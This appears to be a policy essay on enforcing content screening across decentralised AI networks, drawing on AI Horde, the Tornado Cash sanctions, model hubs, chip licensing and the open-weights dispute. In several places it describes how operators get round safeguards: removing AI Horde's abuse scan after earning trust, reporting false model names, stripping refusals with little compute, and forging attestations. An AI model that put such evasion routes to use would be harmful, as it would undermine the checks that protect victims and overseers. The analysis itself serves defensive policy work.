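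The server depends on workers to report what the scan found. Under the instructions for AI Horde's *horde safety*, the software library that contains the scan, a worker that rejects a job because of the scan should report its state as "csam". A worker whose operator had removed the scan would return the picture. The network often stores finished images on servers it rents, so it could scan them again there, where the operator could not remove the scan.

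Operators become "trusted" after running a worker for at least a week and earning a significant amount of kudos, criteria that have little to do with filtering. The server adds a suspicion point when a worker returns images implausibly fast or accepts jobs without finishing them, and enough points can lead to restrictions. Trusted operators no longer receive suspicion points. An operator could therefore earn trust and then remove the image scan without losing that status, unless a moderator noticed and intervened.

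Moderators can pause a malicious worker. The server then sends it fake jobs, so its operator may not notice the pause. Similar fake jobs could test whether a worker still runs the ordinary filter for sexual images.

AI Horde's rules on models have a similar weakness. It keeps lists of approved models with a hash of each file. Image workers need special permission to offer any other model. Text workers don't, but they earn substantially more kudos for reporting a model name on the list, and more for larger models. An operator therefore has a reason to report an approved name while running a model that needs less compute, unless someone checks what the worker runs.

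Most AI Horde volunteers have a strong reason to keep the scan for child abuse material. The project's founder points out that they face serious legal risks if such images turn up on their machines. AI Horde's experience suggests that volunteers will accept a filter that protects them, but it is weak evidence about operators who would rather not screen. Nobody has published how many workers removed the scan.

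When a critic objected to the filter, the founder replied that AI Horde is free software and that anyone could run "a completely uncensored version of it". According to AI Horde's glossary, others can set up their own networks, with separate workers, users and kudos, but the official network was the only public one when the glossary was written.

### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

On Ethereum, researchers could measure what happened when many independent operators filtered transactions and others refused. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides the link between a payment's sender and receiver. It pools many people's deposits, and anyone with the right secret key can withdraw to a new address. Its users included criminals, among them the North Korean hackers who stole more than $600 million from the blockchain project Ronin in 2022. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's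 sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash.

No one could delete the programs from the blockchain, so the only way left to stop a transaction was to keep it out of the blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. Specialised firms called builders usually assemble these blocks, and relays pass them to an operator called a proposer, who picks one to add to the chain. After the sanctions, several relays began to reject blocks containing transactions that involved the listed addresses.

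At first, most of the Ethereum network filtered transactions. Relays that claimed to comply with the sanctions delivered more than 80% of the blocks made by outside builders, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). Among all blocks, the compliant share was around 80% in November 2022 and later fell to 27% as the use of relays without filters grew, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*.

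*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found that every relay that filtered still let some prohibited transactions through, though rarely. They appeared in 0.21% of blocks from the relay run by Flashbots, compared with more than 14% of blocks from Manifold, which did not filter. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on Ethereum's transaction market, gives the example of addresses that OFAC added to its list in November 2022. If a relay misses a prohibited transaction, nobody can remove it from the blockchain afterwards.

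The filtering delayed transactions without stopping them. Ten days after the sanctions, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin predicted that if 80% of proposers filtered, a prohibited transaction would still get in after an average of five blocks, or about a minute (Blockworks, *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*). At 99% filtering, the average wait would be 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. The same arithmetic applies to the search for an unscreened node.

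*SoK* measured a shorter delay. Prohibited transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds, 68% longer than the 8.87 seconds for other transactions. One possible reason for the shorter delay is that a median is lower than an average when a few transactions wait much longer than the rest. Another is that the share of filtered blocks may have been below 80% for part of the period. A person moving stolen money would hardly have noticed the extra six seconds.

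Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the operators who kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) summarises their findings on the ten largest proposers, which together produced over half of all blocks. The number of blocks containing these transactions ranged from none to more than 700 a month per proposer, and each proposer's attitude hardly changed over time. The two largest, which produced about 40% of blocks, continued to accept the transactions.

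The two largest proposers could have avoided most Tornado Cash transactions at little cost by refusing blocks from one firm, Titan Builder. A proposer cannot see what a block contains before choosing it, but it can see who built it, and from August 2023 nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions that these two accepted came from Titan. Higher fees do not explain why they accepted these blocks, which paid 15% to 23% less than others.

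The economists infer that some large operators value a network open to everyone for its own sake. These proposers may instead have taken whichever block paid most at the time, regardless of its contents. The first explanation would be a problem for safety rules that rely on deposits, because an operator acting on principle may accept a loss that would deter one who only wants profit. An operator indifferent to a block's contents should be easier to influence with a fee or a penalty.

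Filtering would probably be harder on an AI network than it was on Ethereum, because relays only had to compare addresses with a published list, while a screening program has to classify requests by their meaning. Avoiding the filters would take users more effort, though, since they would have to search for a node that gives unscreened answers. A prohibited Ethereum transaction just waited until an operator included it.

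The sanctions on Tornado Cash affected its users much more than the network. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash's deposits, withdrawals, balances and new users on Ethereum and two other blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Use fell steeply after the sanctions, and the pools for large amounts emptied first. Use did not recover in the roughly three months of data after the US government lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

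Most transactions could still get through within seconds or minutes, so blocking by operators cannot explain much of this decline. Fear of prosecution and damage to the service's reputation are more likely causes, though other changes in the cryptocurrency market may have contributed. As users leave a pool, it also hides the remaining users less well, which gives them another reason to leave.

Sanctions might similarly discourage firms and cautious individuals from using an AI node known for not screening its answers. But every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal is on a public record, so its users could expect others to see that their money had passed through it. The fraudster's request for bank letters leaves no public record, and a node without filters can answer one customer well even if all the others have left.

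## Proposals for enforcement outside the node

Sanctions drove people away from Tornado Cash even though operators barely delayed its transactions, so outside pressure can work when filtering fails. For AI nodes, that pressure could come from the law or from whoever supplies an operator with models, machines, customers or chips. A supplier has leverage only if the operator can't easily get the same thing elsewhere.

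| Who holds the control | What they can refuse | What the operator can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | To host a model or keep an account open | Use a saved copy or another site |
| Commercial host | To run a model or rent out a machine | Change hosts or buy a machine |
| Request router | To send customers | Take orders directly |
| Model developer | To publish the weights | Use the best model that others have published |
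| Government | Permission to alter, sell or deploy a model | Stay anonymous or operate from another country |
| Chipmaker or licensing body | Permission for a chip to run | Use older chips or tamper with new ones |

### Model hubs

Hugging Face hosts about 3 million open models. Nvidia is buying it for $12.9 billion, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to use the site.

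Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent and any sexual material involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy*, users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and suspend accounts.

Hugging Face has applied these rules unevenly. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user who hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics. The tools were LoRAs, small files that adapt an existing image model. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations a year earlier, but many others remained, and most of the users identified then still seemed to have accounts. The filenames showed that the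 tools were for an image model used mainly for pornography, so the company could have found them without inspecting any weights. It would have no such clue if someone planned to use a model to forge bank letters.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, a service that runs models on the company's cloud. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026, and seven undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture on request. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% of the Spaces the group audited had any output moderation. AI Forensics also opened a Space that recorded requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Hugging Face could screen such requests itself, since it provides the machines.

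When a hub removes a file, existing copies remain. The model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users then saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which may discourage someone acting on impulse.

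A hub could also restrict who may publish. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears repeated cyberattacks will force open platforms to do this. Requiring verified identities would make it harder for a banned uploader to return, but would also burden independent researchers and hobbyists. It would not affect an operator who only downloads models, because most models on the site can be downloaded without an account.

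### Commercial hosts and routers

A company that runs a model for its customers is the operator, so it can apply screening that customers cannot remove. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the filters offered by four large providers. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers must call themselves, and AWS sells a filter that customers configure. Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm but does not let them adjust its filter for child sexual abuse material. A law that only required providers to offer "output filtering" might therefore let customers decide whether to use it.

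A company that rents out whole machines has less control, because the customer chooses the software. It can still check the customer's identity, count the hours of chip use and watch power and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The signals would not reveal whether a node screened an answer. A customer turned away by one company can also split the work among several others or buy a machine.

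A router is better placed to screen text because it receives the text before any node does. It could run the screening program itself, as AI Horde's central server does with its first filter, and the node's operator could not remove the program. This would protect a clinic that sends every question through the router, but the fraudster can avoid the screening by connecting to a node directly.

The router would have to read every request to do this. Ansari compares government monitoring of individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement requires.

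### Staged release

A developer can restrict access to a model until it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, which could include a monitored online service, retraining on the developer's own servers and access for vetted security teams. The developer would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Meanwhile, defenders could repair weaknesses that the model finds, so a model too dangerous to publish now might be safer to publish later.

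The company acknowledges that each group of defenders given access adds people who might misuse it. The stages also have to follow one another quickly, or defenders will be practising on an outdated model.

Operators can instead use a comparable model from a developer who did not wait, so staging gives defenders at most the time until such a model appears. Its value depends on how much they accomplish before then.

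### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ansari points out that no comparable threshold applies to running a model.

Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set a separate threshold for people who modify a model. As a rule, a modifier takes on a developer's duties, limited to the modification, only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less computing. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Someone who removes a model's refusals would therefore ordinarily not acquire a developer's duties, though other laws may still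 apply to how they use the model.

Lawmakers can instead forbid particular uses or tools. Amendments to the AI Act ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. Transformer reports that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in Britain and the United States, but that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making them, though Britain had passed one.

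A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures against open models in July 2026, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

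Legal duties bind operators whom a government can identify and reach. A registered company that answers medical questions has a business to lose, and its customers can ask for evidence that it complies. An anonymous operator abroad has much less to fear. Even when an operator is within reach of the law, a regulator needs a reason to suspect them before inspecting their home computer.

### Licences built into chips

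Only a few companies make advanced GPUs. Several researchers therefore propose chips that stop working without permission.

Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits each control a part that the chip needs. Each circuit holds an allowance that computing uses up. To renew the allowance, the circuit generates a random number and a licensing body signs a new licence for it. The circuit checks the signature against a key fixed in the silicon. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance runs out and the chip fails. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

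The research organisation RAND describes a milder version that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests the basic idea is commercially workable.

Both designs control how much a chip can compute but not which program it runs. To enforce screening, the licensing body would have to make licences conditional on inspections, or the chip would have to recognise approved software. A proposal called FlexHEG adds a second processor, in a sealed enclosure, that monitors the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It could in principle block the chip from proceeding until it received proof that an approved screening program was loaded. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

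Someone would then have to decide what to approve. If the chip accepted only listed models, a hospital that retrained one to understand its own records would need approval for the new version. If it checked only the serving program, an operator could load altered weights into an approved program. Regulators might limit the requirement to very capable models, but the chip would need a reliable way to identify them. Putting the check in the GPU's driver would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but the driver is software on the operator's machine, so the operator could try to alter it.

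Ansari rates these mechanisms as needing research and development, and cites a review that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread. If development began in April 2026, the date of his paper, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

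Chips already sold have none of these circuits. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but they were made for debugging and are accessible through its firmware, so they are a weak defence against a hostile owner. Operators could keep running today's open-weight models on these older chips for as long as the chips last. Licences would matter more for future models that are too large for old hardware or run too slowly on it, and those models are more likely to run in big data centres.

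Better algorithms would weaken the control further. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If this continued for five and a half years, the shortest of these timelines, training a model as capable as today's would take about 1/420 as much computation, and older, unlicensed chips might be enough.

Chip licences would also give their signer great power. A government that controlled the signing key could shut down machines in another country, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. Some proposals require several governments to approve a licence, but nobody has built such a system or settled what happens if one government fails to respond. Owners would need continuing permission to use chips they had paid for, and a fault in the licensing system could stop a hospital's computers. A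 processor that inspects all data entering and leaving the chip also threatens the privacy of the clinic's patients, unless its design prevents it from revealing that data.

A determined owner may still defeat the chip's protections, as researchers did when they forged attestations. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. This suits a data centre that inspectors visit, but a broken seal in a private home goes undetected unless someone comes to inspect it.

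### What the readiness ratings measure

In his September paper, Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI while it runs. He placed fifteen in the top category, "currently deployable", which means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. It does not mean that the complete control exists or withstands attack.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
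| Filtering outputs | Currently deployable | All four providers offer it |
| Restricting access by customer | Currently deployable | All four providers do it |
| Attesting that a model ran in a TEE | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | Suitable hardware is on sale, but the providers' AI services do not offer attested answers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Requires research, roughly 5 to 10 years | Proofs for the largest models cost too much |

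The estimate for attested answers reflects commercial choices more than missing technology. Ansari says the providers could adapt equipment they already have if a regulator required it. Jin and colleagues' prototype supports this, because it produced attested answers on rented AWS hardware. In April, Ansari had rated attestation for AI chips lower, partly because protected GPUs could not yet work together. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on eight protected GPUs largely remove that objection.

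Two to three years is therefore plausible for a large provider that has to comply, and a specialised service could be quicker. This estimate does not extend to independent nodes, because Ansari based the ratings on commercial providers and excluded home computers and unsupervised open-weight models. Using a stranger's server would still require evidence of who has physical custody of it.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against adversaries with different roles and resources. He rated none adequate against a state that runs its own models, and only three partly effective. He rated filtering adequate against an operator with few resources, but inadequate against one with moderate resources, who can host a model independently and turn the filter off. With open weights, even an operator with few resources may need only a download and a small edit to do this, so the "adequate" rating does not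 apply to a network of strangers' nodes.

His rating of attestation is also doubtful in places. He expects a state to be able to compromise the keys behind it but considers it adequate against an operator with moderate resources, although the researchers who forged attestations needed far less than a state's resources. He also does not rate it adequate against the weaker operator, which is hard to explain.

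The paper's rating of zero-knowledge proofs is partly out of date because FlashProve and Sable appeared two months later. Their proofs still take dozens of times as much GPU time as running the model, so the objection about the amount of computation remains.

These are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms independently, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

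Ansari finds no shared system that could monitor a model that someone runs at home from open weights, and relies on hardware controls instead. His April paper rated most of these controls as undeveloped, so neither paper offers a technical measure that would restrict that person today.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. While the US government considered restrictions, technology companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing a ban. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei responded three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

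Amodei does not want a ban either. In his post for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He and the signatories disagree about whether openness makes AI safer and about what should happen before a release.

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. The company had to rely on an open-weight model, the Chinese GLM 5.2, to investigate the attack on its servers, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The developer of a closed model could instead give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but they would need access before an attack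 began, and the developer could withdraw it.

Amodei's strongest reply is that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. An example from computer security does not answer this, because a defender there may be able to repair a system within hours. Neither side has shown how large the biological risk is, and Amodei wants tests to settle it.

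The signatories also expect many independent researchers to find and fix more weaknesses than one company could. The experiments on safeguards support the claim about finding weaknesses, because Hossain and colleagues could not have retrained 21 models without access to the weights. Fixing weaknesses is harder because an operator who benefits from one can keep the old version of the model, whereas users of open-source software usually want security updates.

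They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since an intruder or a hidden fault could affect everyone who depends on them. Open models reduce that dependence. But the developer of a closed model can repair it for all customers or shut it down, and nobody can do either for weights that people have already downloaded.

Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The signatories also favour testing, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late for published weights. The two positions are closer than they appear if tests can demonstrate the danger before release. Tests of an open model would have to include versions whose safeguards the testers had removed, as Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling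 did.

Testing binds only developers whose governments require it, so operators could download an untested model from a country without that requirement. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and is buying the main site that distributes them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims against independent evidence, but not a reason to dismiss them.

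The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for putting less effort into controlling models and more into making society resilient to misuse. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and web browsers are better places for defences. The same reasoning applies to the forged bank letters. A bank can give customers a safe way to confirm messages and can delay suspicious transfers, and neither depends on which node wrote the letter or whether it screened the request.

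Resilience helps least when the first failure is catastrophic. Suppliers of biological materials can check their customers, but this helps less if attackers need only widely available materials, as Amodei fears. Defences also take time and money to build, and staged release could provide some of that time. But defences protect people even when the operator already has the weights and a machine to run them on, unlike controls on hubs, hosts or future chips.
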